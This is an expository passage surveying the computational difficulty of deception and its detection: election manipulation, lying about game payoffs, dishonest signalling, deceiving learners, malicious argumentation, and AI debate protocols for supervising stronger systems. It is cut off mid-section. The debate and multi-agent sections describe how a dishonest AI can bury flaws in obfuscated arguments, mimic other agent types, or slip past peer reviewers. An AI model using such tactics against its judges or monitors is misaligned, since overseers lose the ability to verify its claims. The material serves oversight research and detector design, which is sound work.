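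The conspirators should all put p first, which gives p 96 points. But each of them also has to put a or b second, and this gives away another 48 points:

- If a and b get 24 points each, they finish on 93 and p wins.
- If one gets 30 and the other 18, the first finishes on 99 and beats p.

The conspirators therefore succeed only if they can divide their weights equally. Here they can, because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. Three conspirators with weights based on 3, 3 and 2 would have the same total weight but would fail.

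However, the partition problem is hard only when the numbers are enormous. The conspirators can go through the list once and record every total they could give to a. For 50 shareholders with a million shares between them, this takes about 50 million steps at most.

Conspirators who only want to stop a candidate h have an easier problem under Borda, Copeland and maximin. For each rival, they check whether h would still win if they all ranked that rival first and h last. If h wins every time, they can't stop h with any other ballots. Under STV, stopping a candidate is NP-complete for a weighted coalition even with only four candidates.

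Conitzer and Sandholm also considered a manipulator who doesn't know how the others will vote. With weighted votes, even a single manipulator's problem is NP-hard under Borda, Copeland, maximin and STV. They suggest that this might make people less concerned about manipulation, since voters rarely know much about one another's ballots. But in the proof, the manipulator's vote has a weight of zero, and the hard part is deciding whether the chosen candidate has any chance of winning. A real manipulator could simulate 10,000 elections for each ballot and estimate its chance of success to within about one percentage point.

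Conitzer and Sandholm themselves call NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee", because most instances may still be easy.

### How often manipulation is easy

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested how well STV resists manipulation in practice. He chose STV because it is the only commonly used voting rule that is NP-hard to manipulate when all votes count equally.

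Walsh's program looks for a ballot that would elect a chosen candidate, assuming the manipulator knows all the other ballots. It runs the count round by round and leaves the manipulator's ballot blank until a choice matters. If the manipulator's vote could save the candidate about to be eliminated, the search splits into two branches, one where it does and one where it doesn't. A branch ends if the chosen candidate is eliminated. In most rounds one vote makes no difference, so the search splits much less often than in the worst case.

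The table shows average running times when all rankings were equally likely. The older method is by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang.

| Voters and candidates | Older method | Walsh's method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 1 hour 49 minutes | 3 minutes |

In the worst case, the older method's running time grows by 62% with each extra candidate, which multiplies it by more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. When Walsh kept the number of voters fixed and added candidates, the search grew by about 0.8% per candidate. When he increased both numbers together, from 64 of each to 128 of each, the search became 165 times as long, or about 8% longer for each extra candidate. This is still exponential growth, but few elections have 128 candidates.

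Walsh got similar results with votes based on real ones. One set came from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and another from a university committee that had ranked candidates for a job. Almost all of the millions of elections he tested were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation. Searches took longest when there were many voters and many candidates, but in those elections a single voter could rarely change the result.

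*Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that a single voter can easily solve the problem in any STV election with at most a hundred voters and a hundred candidates.

Coalitions showed a similar pattern in Walsh's experiments. When the coalition's size was about the square root of the number of other voters, it could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The hardest cases to compute involved smaller coalitions, which had little chance of success. Walsh tested only coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, and plans in which members vote differently could be harder to compute. He also describes a theorem by Xia and Conitzer that covers STV and many other rules. According to the theorem, a coalition in a large election is usually either too small to change the result or large enough to elect anyone easily, with only a narrow range of sizes in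 between.

Other theorems show that opportunities for manipulation can't be extremely rare. *Elections can be manipulated often* (Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, 2008) proves this for three-candidate rules that treat all candidates alike and are far from giving one voter all the power. Under these rules, a random voter who replaces a sincere ballot with a random one gets a better result with non-negligible probability, which Walsh gives as at least a constant divided by the number of voters. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) removes the condition that the rule must treat candidates alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extends the result to any larger number of candidates.

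With three candidates, a voter has only six rankings to try, so we learn more from these theorems about how often a voter can gain than about how hard it is to find the right ballot. The guarantee is also weak in a large electorate. With a million voters, a chance of around one in a million would satisfy it.

Computational hardness gives elections little protection against a voter who knows the other ballots. Not knowing those ballots, or having only one vote among thousands, is probably a bigger obstacle.

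### Lying about payoffs

In *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) study a lie told before a game begins. Each player announces how much every outcome is worth to them. The players then compute a Nash equilibrium of the announced game and expect one another to follow it, but a liar can play a different strategy.

In their first example, the liar chooses Up or Down and the victim chooses Left or Right. The liar's true payoff comes first in each pair:

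| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the announcements were truthful, the liar would play Down, which is always better for it than Up. The victim would respond with Left, and both would get 1. Instead, the liar announces that Down is worth −1 to it whatever the victim does. The victim therefore expects Up and chooses Right. The liar plays Down and gets 2, while the victim gets 0. Unlike the poacher who imitates another type, this liar doesn't have to act as if the lie were true.

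With two players, the liar can find the best lie of this kind in polynomial time. For each profitable outcome, the liar uses a linear program to check whether the victim's action is a best response to some mixed strategy of the liar's. If so, the liar can announce that they value all outcomes equally, which makes that mixed strategy part of an equilibrium.

This announcement may leave several equilibria, and the victim could follow a different one. The lie in the example is more reliable because the false game has only one equilibrium. With at least three players, it is coNP-hard to decide whether some lie achieves a given payoff and leaves only one equilibrium.

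Without that extra requirement, the liar's problem is still NP-complete for three or more players. Procaccia and Rosenschein suggest that manipulation may therefore not be a major concern in these games, but they leave open how hard the problem is in typical cases.

The proof gives little support to this suggestion. In the games it uses, the liar has only one action, and nothing the liar announces affects what the other two players do, so lying is useless. The hard part is deciding whether the other two have an equilibrium in which one of them sometimes takes a particular action, which would be just as hard for an honest player. A lie in an ordinary three-player game may be as easy to find as the one in the example.

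Some of these lies help the victim too. In another example, both players get 1 if they are truthful, but one can raise both payoffs to 9 by making a false announcement.

### Announcing one rule and following another

The deceiver may also be an outsider whom the players trust. In *Honest Signaling in Zero-Sum Games Is Hard, and Lying Is Even Harder*, Rubinstein (2017) gives the example of a mechanic who inspects a used car. He promises to report any problem he finds in an hour, but he secretly favours the seller, so he always reports that the car is in excellent condition.

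Suppose the car is equally likely to be worth £8,000 or £2,000, the inspection always reveals which, and the buyer pays what he expects the car to be worth given the mechanic's report. If the mechanic keeps his promise, the price is £5,000 on average. Other honest policies give the same average. For example, if the mechanic promised to say nothing, the buyer would pay £5,000 every time. If the mechanic lies, he raises the price to £8,000 every time.

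In Rubinstein's general model, Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They know how likely each possible payoff table is, but only Sam, the signaller, sees the real one. Sam announces a *signalling scheme*, which specifies the signal he will send for each table, and then sends a public signal. Alice and Bob use the scheme to interpret the signal and play an equilibrium of the game they expect. Sam wants to maximize Alice's average payoff.

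A dishonest Sam secretly follows a different scheme from the one he announced. He can only send signals that the announced scheme also uses, so no signal proves that he is lying.

#### The honest signaller's problem

Finding a good scheme is hard even when Sam is honest. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Rubinstein proves that finding a scheme within some small fixed distance of the best one takes roughly n^(log n) steps, where n is the size of the game. This *quasi-polynomial* time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. An algorithm by Cheng and colleagues runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the bound is close to the best possible.

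The lower bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithms claimed in October 2026 would refute.

#### The dishonest signaller's problem

The result for a dishonest Sam assumes only that P ≠ NP. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Rubinstein proves that it is NP-hard to find a pair of schemes, one announced and one secret, that comes within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best payoff. This standard is so low that, for n = 20, a pair meets it even if Alice earns 0.999999 less than she could have. A similar result for honest schemes is unlikely, because the quasi-polynomial algorithm would then solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time.

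The proof uses a kind of confidence trick. Bob can gamble or take a safe option. Gambling is almost always a mistake for Bob and gives Alice a payoff of 1, while the safe option gives her 0. But with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the players are in a special game where gambling might benefit Bob if he had a good enough tip about the payoffs.

Sam announces that he will send a tip in the special game and otherwise report that he has nothing to say. In fact, he always sends a tip. Bob thinks he is in the special game, so he gambles, and Alice almost always gets 1.

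The hard part is designing a tip good enough to tempt Bob. Rubinstein builds the special game from a list of conditions. Either all of them can hold together, or a fixed fraction must always fail. Sam can make gambling look better than the safe option in the first case, but no announcement can do so in the second, so Bob always plays safe there. Finding even a poor approximation to Sam's best lie would therefore show which case is true, which is NP-hard to determine.

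#### A lie that is hard to design but easy to detect

Although this lie is hard to design, Bob could easily detect it. For n = 20, an honest Sam would send a tip about once in a million games, while the dishonest Sam sends one every time. If Bob initially thought there was a 1% chance that Sam was dishonest, a single tip would make him about 99.99% sure.

The lie works because the model assumes that neither Alice nor Bob ever doubts the announced scheme. Rubinstein acknowledges this weakness and expects that players who kept meeting the same signaller would eventually stop believing him.

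The hardness result also doesn't make simple lies harder to come up with. The mechanic can decide to always praise the car without any computation.

### Misleading someone who learns from the past

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies deception that develops over many rounds. Its example is a pool player's hustle. The victim is a learner who expects the deceiver's future actions to resemble past ones. In each round, the learner chooses the action that would have earned the most against all of the deceiver's previous actions, considering only how often the deceiver took each action and not the order.

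Ahmadi and colleagues count play as non-deceptive if the player announces a mixed strategy and sticks to it. Randomness alone is therefore not deceptive, since the opponent knows the probabilities. The best strategy of this kind is the leader's best commitment in a Stackelberg game. Over T rounds, the *deception bonus* is

(payoff from the best sequence of actions) − T × (payoff per round from the best announced strategy).

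#### A bonus of 51 points

In one of the paper's games, the deceiver plays a or b, and the learner tries to play the same action. The learner wins a point from the deceiver if they match and loses a point to the deceiver if they differ. The learner can also play c, which earns it a tiny amount and gives the deceiver nothing. When several actions look equally good, the learner picks the first in alphabetical order.

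Suppose the deceiver alternates between b and a:

| Round | Past plays of a and b | Learner | Deceiver | Deceiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | c | b | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | b | a | 1 |

Whenever b is ahead, the learner expects b and the deceiver plays a. When the counts are equal, the learner sees no advantage in guessing and plays c. The deceiver then plays b, which loses no points and puts b ahead again. Over 100 rounds, the deceiver earns one point in the first round and one in each of the 50 even rounds, for a total of 51.

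The best announced strategy earns 0. If the deceiver announces equal probabilities, the learner always plays c. If one action is noticeably more likely, the learner plays that action and wins on average. No sequence earns more than 51 in this game, so the deception bonus is exactly 51.

This deception would be obvious to anyone who looked at the order of the actions, because they alternate. Ahmadi and colleagues also report that other researchers have characterised the learning rules that never allow a deception bonus.

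#### When the best deception is easy to compute

In the alternating game, the deceiver has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences over 100 rounds, or about 10³⁰. But the learner responds only to the counts, so many sequences lead to the same situation. There are only about 5,000 pairs of counts, and a computer can calculate the best payoff for each pair, starting with the smallest counts, a method called *dynamic programming*.

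In general, the first dynamic program's running time grows as T^k, where T is the number of rounds and k is the number of actions the deceiver can take. The program is efficient if k is small, but with ten actions and 100 rounds, T^k is 10²⁰. A second dynamic program works when the learner remembers only the last m rounds. Its running time grows in proportion to T but exponentially with m, so it is practical for short memories.

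Some deceptions take a very long time to prepare. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the deceiver has four preparatory actions, with weights of 11, 13, 17 and 19, and a fifth that can win a large prize. The learner is deceived only when the number of times the deceiver has played each preparatory action, multiplied by that action's weight, is the same for all four. This takes at least 12,900 rounds. A deceiver who repeats a short pattern of actions may therefore never win the prize.

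#### When it is hard

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence against this learner is NP-hard when the number of actions can grow. It is also NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, or to come within T^α of it for any fixed α between 0 and 1. This is true even in zero-sum games.

The proof turns a 3-SAT problem with n switches into a game with n + 1 rounds. For each switch, the deceiver has an "on" action and an "off" action. A final action, Done, wins a huge prize if the learner plays it in the same round. The learner will play Done only if the deceiver's first n actions set every switch once and satisfy every condition.

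With three switches, the learner's possible actions have these scores after three rounds:

| Learner's action | Score |
|---|---|
| Bet on a switch that the deceiver has set once | −4 |
| Bet on a switch that the deceiver has set twice | −2 |
| Bet on a condition that the deceiver has satisfied | −4 or lower |
| Bet on a condition that the deceiver has not satisfied | 0 |
| Done | −3 |

The learner picks the action with the highest score. If the deceiver has set a switch twice or left a condition unsatisfied, some other action scores more than −3, so the learner doesn't play Done. The deceiver therefore has to solve the 3-SAT problem to win the prize.

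The prize has to be so large that nothing else in the game matters, because otherwise the deceiver could ignore it and still come close to the best payoff. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is NP-hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with the number of rounds.

#### Profiting without the best deception

A deceiver can often do well without solving the hard problem. When the learner remembers only the last m rounds and the deceiver's payoffs are never negative, a method from Ahmadi and colleagues earns at least half of the best possible payoff, in time polynomial in m for a fixed number of actions. The method divides the game into blocks of m rounds. The best sequence must earn at least half of its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks, so the deceiver can use every other block to shape the learner's memory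 and exploit it in the next.

A deceiver who knows only that the learner uses one of a list of rules can try the best plan against each rule and gradually favour whichever plan earns the most. In a long enough game, this also earns close to half of the best possible payoff. The method requires an action that gives both players a payoff of zero, which the deceiver can repeat to clear the learner's memory.

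Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the deception bonus in games with random payoffs, using 500 games for each setting. In zero-sum games, the average bonus increased with the number of actions and was roughly proportional to the number of rounds. In games where the players' payoffs were independent, the bonus was always small, perhaps because these games often have outcomes that suit both players. Deception therefore seems to benefit the deceiver most when the players are opponents, which is also when the observer most needs protection.

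If P ≠ NP, the hardness theorem implies that no efficient method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal deception in every game. A particular game may still have a profitable deception, and in the alternating game the best one is just a pattern of two actions.

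## Arguments that cost too much to check

Computational hardness can also help the deceiver. In an argument, the speaker decides what the listener has to check, so a dishonest speaker can make the checking take too long.

### Burying a contradiction

Software agents can make joint decisions by arguing. One agent makes an assertion in formal logic, another attacks it with contradicting statements, and the group acts on the assertions that survive. In *Malicious Argumentation*, Denzinger summarises work with Kuipers, first published in 2010, on how a dishonest agent can exploit this process.

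Before accepting an attack, an agent has to check that the attacking statements contradict the assertion and don't contradict one another. Without the second check, an agent could use one contradictory set of statements to refute any assertion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

In first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of some kind, both checks are undecidable. Agents therefore stop after a fixed amount of work and use a default, such as accepting the attack. A dishonest agent can make an argument needlessly complex so that the check reaches this limit before it finishes.

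Even a check that always finishes can take too long. Suppose an agent claims that a warehouse was empty at the start of June. A rival replies that the warehouse held 21 shipments, which all left on different days within the first 20 days of the month. The reply contradicts the claim, but it also contradicts itself, because 20 days are too few for 21 shipments to leave on different days.

A person can see this by counting. A simple checker that tries days for one shipment after another has to go through all 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) arrangements of the first 20 shipments to establish that the last one never fits. At a billion arrangements a second, this takes 77 years.

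A longer time limit gives little protection. If the rival adds one shipment and one day, the list of statements, written out in basic logic, grows by only about 15%, but the checker has 21 times as many arrangements to try. A programmer could add a counting method to the checker, but the rival could then hide a different kind of contradiction.

### Rejecting whatever takes too long

The listener can instead reject every argument it can't check in time. This stops the rival, but Denzinger warns that the listener will also reject valid arguments and become more and more isolated.

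Suppose an agent receives 950 valid arguments and 50 phony ones. One in ten of the valid arguments is too complex for the agent to check, and all the phony ones are designed to be. That leaves 145 arguments it can't check, 95 of them valid. If the agent accepts them all, it accepts every phony argument, but if it rejects them all, it also rejects the 95 valid ones.

### Can complexity protect a dispute from corruption?

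Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, asks whether complexity might instead hinder people who cheat, as Bartholdi and colleagues had hoped it would in elections. Maher models a legal dispute as a game in which a claimant wants a certain argument to stand and a defendant wants to defeat it. They take turns adding arguments from their private stocks, and a player who can't reach her aim on her turn loses. Under the *grounded semantics*, a cautious rule for judging disputes, an argument stands only if arguments that already stand defeat everything that attacks it.

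Players can corrupt the game in two ways. In *collusion*, they agree in advance who will win and plan a sequence of moves that looks normal. In *espionage*, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. Maher calls the game resistant to corruption if corrupting it in either way is harder than choosing an honest move.

| Task under the grounded semantics | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Choosing an honest move | NP-complete |
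| Planning a collusive game | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Finding a sure win through espionage | PSPACE-complete |

The game is therefore resistant, assuming that these classes differ. But as in elections, the protection applies only to the worst case. Honest players face an NP-complete problem at every move, and if real disputes are simple enough for them to manage, they may be simple enough for cheats too. The hardness also doesn't help anyone catch a cheat.

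The result also depends on how the judge decides. The *stable semantics* may allow several verdicts, each of which accepts or rejects every argument. Under this semantics, planning a collusive game is in the same complexity class as choosing an honest move for one of the players, whether the claimant needs just one verdict or all of them to accept her argument.

*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) gives an example of collusion that the earlier model does not detect. The claimant plays A. The defendant can defeat A with B, the claimant can defeat B with C, and the defendant can defeat C with D, so an honest defendant wins. A corrupt defendant plays B and E together, and E defeats her own argument D. When the claimant plays C, she has no useful reply and loses, although she has played more arguments than she needed to.

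Maher's remedy is to forbid superfluous arguments, so a player may not make a move if part of it would have achieved her aim. An auditor could then point out that B alone was enough, which would show that the defendant broke the rule. Maher proves that the rule never puts an honest player at a disadvantage, because some move without superfluous arguments always does at least as well. With the rule in place, the game resists collusion and espionage for all the aims in the 2016 paper.

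Requiring players to use as few arguments as possible would be too strict. In one of Maher's examples, a player loses if she answers two arguments with a single argument that attacks both, but wins if she answers each separately.

### Judging participants by their behaviour

An observer who can't check the arguments may still learn something from how people argue. Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, look for participants who lie, by making points they don't believe, or hide, by keeping quiet about relevant points they do believe. They measure three things:

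- *Activity* is the share of a participant's turns in which they contribute something.
- *Opinionatedness* is how consistently their contributions push the main claim in one direction.
- *Classifiability* is how closely their contributions match the views of one of several known camps.

Kontarinis and Toni expected liars to be unusually active, opinionated and hard to classify, and hiders to be opinionated but inactive. They tested this on 100,000 simulated debates with 12 participants each. In every debate, six participants could lie and six could hide, including three who could do both. In the table, a liar is someone who lied more than the average participant, and a hider is someone who hid more than the average participant. About a third of participants met each definition.

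| | Flagged participants who were guilty | Guilty participants flagged | Innocent participants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 69% | 41% | 9% |
| Hiding | 52% | 54% | 24% |

The flags are clearly better than guessing, and they require no logical checking. But nearly a third of the participants flagged as liars were innocent, and the test missed most of the liars. The simulated participants also followed a fixed strategy and did not try to avoid detection. A real liar could look less active by passing now and then. Kontarinis and Toni used simulations because they knew of no collection of real debates with identified liars. They suggest treating the flags only as warnings.

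### Two debaters and a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that a person could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging a debate between two of them. Each debater looks for flaws in the other's case, and they narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

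Under the original theorem, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a judge limited to polynomial time can answer any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. This is believed to be far more than the judge could verify from a single written proof. Suppose the question is whether the first player in a board game can force a win. A full proof would have to cover every reply by the second player, and with ten possible replies at each of 20 turns, that makes 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, the two sides play one game, and the judge sees who wins. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater on that side will always win.

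The theorem requires debaters who can always find the best move, however much computation it takes. Real systems can't, and a dishonest debater can take advantage of this.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater presents an argument that must contain a flaw, but neither the judge nor the honest debater can find it.

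Suppose Alice presents a 1,000-step argument with exactly one false step. Her honest opponent, Bob, knows that her conclusion is wrong, but neither of them knows which step is false. The judge has time to check one step. Bob can only pick one at random, so 999 times in 1,000 the judge finds nothing wrong and Alice wins. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps. The judge could instead believe Bob whenever he says there is an error, but a dishonest Bob could then defeat every valid argument of this length.

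Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain how this can happen with an easy question. Alice claims that a number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can discover this with the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without finding its factors. Alice can argue for her claim without knowing the factors, by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor. To show where she is wrong, Bob has to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is intractable.

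The problem isn't confined to contrived examples, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose by itself in earlier experiments.

### Estimating instead of locating

Their solution, *prover-estimator debate*, doesn't require Bob to find the error. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. The debate works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice has a chance of winning a small opening prize, and this chance is the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
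2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines which subclaims count as true, and therefore whether the claim they support does. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, he pays her the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
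5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with higher stakes each time.
6. When the subclaim is simple enough, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice splits her 1,000 steps into ten groups of 100, then splits one group into ten smaller groups, then splits one of those into single steps. Bob gives her conclusion a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the ten groups contains an error and that each is equally likely to contain it, so each group has a 90% chance of being sound. Within the group that Alice picks, he gives each smaller group a 99% chance of being sound and each single step a 99.9% chance.

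These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing on average from the random draws. She can't gain from the judge's verdict either. If she says that 99.9% is too low, she wins 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, which averages to zero. She also misses the opening prize that a truthful answer would have won her, so Bob has beaten the argument without knowing where the error is.

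### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob could use the same estimates against a valid argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob insists that one is false. His estimate of the conclusion is as wrong as possible, but his estimate for any single step is off by only 0.001, so he receives almost no penalty from the judge's verdict.

An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If ρ is small, a large error about the main claim must come with a fairly large error about some subclaim.

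If a claim requires ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a single error placed at random overturns the claim, but any given subclaim is wrong only a tenth of the time. If the claim is instead that most of 300 studies support a drug, and 200 do, at least 50 of those 200 must be wrong to overturn it. With those 50 errors placed at random, each supporting study is wrong a quarter of the time, so ρ is only 4.

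### What the theorem guarantees

For a debate with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, and her argument doesn't have to be stable.

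Alice therefore does best by answering truthfully if she has a stable argument. If all her arguments are unstable, she may lose even when she is right, but the instability doesn't help her win when she is wrong.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions and doesn't ensure a correct result in any particular debate. Bob's computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so ten subclaims already contribute a factor of about a billion. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs this strategy using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising stronger AI systems should make learning central.

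An earlier preprint also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### A simpler protocol and a lower limit

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since proposed a replacement protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ, the claim's sensitivity to errors in the subclaims. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

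Suppose Alice claims that 200 of the 300 studies support the drug, when at most 150 do. At least 50 of her 200 claims must be false, so a randomly chosen one is false at least a quarter of the time. If the argument has three levels of this kind, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance per debate of reaching a falsehood that the judge can recognise. About 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her, although the full argument has 27 million parts.

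If Alice instead claims that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, one false claim would remove the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee applies to every individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, whereas prover-estimator debate requires Bob to have adapted to Alice's strategy.

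Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only the judge's verdicts, without examining how the judge reaches them. Any such protocol needs around ρ^d verdicts. For the 1,000-step argument, ρ is 10 at each of three levels, so being right 95% of the time takes at least 900 verdicts. Better rules of debate therefore can't greatly reduce the number of verdicts needed to check a long chain in which every step has to be true, unless somebody has another way to find the false step.

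Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that most of the favourable evidence comes from tests in which the judge can't see the reference material, which makes the judge's task artificially difficult. It proposes a form of mediation instead, in which the two sides look for the core of their disagreement and acknowledge each other's valid points. Neither paper establishes how often arguments about real questions are stable.

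### Asking the speaker for a proof

A listener can sometimes avoid searching for a flaw by making the speaker supply something that is easy to check. For example, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* notes that an AI system claiming a formula is satisfiable can provide a satisfying assignment. The judge then only has to check that assignment.

The same demand would stop the rival with the 21 shipments. Every agent that presents a set of statements would also have to describe one situation in which they are all true. An honest agent with 20 shipments can provide a timetable, which the listener can check against a few thousand statements in a single pass. The rival can't provide one, because none exists. The listener can then reject any argument presented without such a description, and would reject a valid argument only when the agent presenting it couldn't find a description.

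In the debate about the prime number, Bob could win by proving his own answer. He can use the Miller–Rabin test to find a number that proves Alice's number is composite, and the judge can check the proof quickly. Bob loses the original debate only because the rules require him to find the false step in Alice's argument.

For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If Alice had to write her 1,000 steps in Lean, the computer would find the false one, even though neither debater knew where it was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

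Some true claims have no proof that can be checked quickly. Unless NP = coNP, these include some claims that a program never lies. In first-order logic, no proof system can establish the consistency of every consistent set of statements. Many everyday claims also depend on human judgment, which a computer can't verify step by step.

Even when a proof exists, writing it out may take too much work. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024, avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the debaters to write out their whole case in steps that a person could judge. For the program in the earlier example, a debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works. An honest programmer who couldn't do that much work would lose the debate, even if the code were correct.

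## What the hardness results mean for building a detector

Somebody who wants to build a detector and finds a theorem that the job is NP-hard shouldn't necessarily give up. It helps to ask five questions about the theorem:

- *Which task does it cover?* It can be hard to find every liar in a network where one honest agent is easy to find.
- *What does the observer see?* Searching a program for a hidden lie is NP-complete, but at run time the observer already has the input.
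- *Does it hold on typical cases?* Manipulating an STV election is NP-complete, yet Walsh's program solved almost every election he tried. Cryptographic hardness is different, because it covers almost every program from a certain source.
- *Is an approximate answer also hard to find?* A leader facing imitators can't efficiently guarantee even a modest share of the best payoff unless P = NP. Other NP-hard problems have good approximations.
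- *Which restriction makes the problem easy?* Often it is a small limit on something, such as the number of liars or types.

### Two hundred agents that review one another

Suppose a company runs 200 software agents arranged in a ring. Each agent reviews the work of the next ten and reports whether each of them is honest. The company believes that at most five agents are deceptive. Finding the smallest set of deceptive agents that fits an arbitrary set of reports is NP-hard.

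That theorem hardly affects this company. The hardness proof uses networks in which every linked pair of agents accuse each other. Here, five liars write only 50 of the 2,000 reports and are the subject of another 50, so at most 100 reports are accusations. With so few liars and so many reviewers per agent, the reports are also enough to identify every liar, and an efficient algorithm can do this.

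The company could also use the deletion method from audit networks, suspending accuser and accused together until no active agent accuses another. This suspends at most five honest agents, and here it also suspends every liar. If one liar were still active, at most four honest agents would have been suspended along with the other four liars. But at least six of the remaining liar's ten reviewers are honest, so at least two of them would still be active and accusing it.

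The company's main problem is the assumption that an honest reviewer always recognises deceptive work. If all 200 agents are copies of one model, a deception that gets past one reviewer will probably get past all ten. A faster algorithm wouldn't help then, because there would be no accusations to analyse.

### Noticing odd behaviour without understanding it

A reviewer who can't work out what a colleague is up to may still notice that they are behaving strangely. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on this idea. The name combines the Hebrew letter aleph with the abbreviation for a standard model of agents who reason about one another under uncertainty.

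They rank agents by how many layers of such reasoning they can manage. A level −1 agent reacts to events without modelling other agents. A level 0 agent assumes others are at level −1, a level 1 agent assumes they are at level 0, and so on. No agent can represent a partner at its own level or above, but a partner one level up can simulate it and predict what it will conclude from any action.

One test game is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two types of sender. Selfish senders start with low offers but raise them when the receiver refuses, up to a limit. Random senders offer anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. The receiver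 therefore bargains with selfish senders and accepts every offer from random ones.

A level 1 sender can exploit this by pretending to be a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the receiver has no reason to find a long run of low ones suspicious. In the simulations, this sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how selfish it was.

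#### The two checks

The detector gives the receiver two checks, which it applies to every kind of sender it knows:

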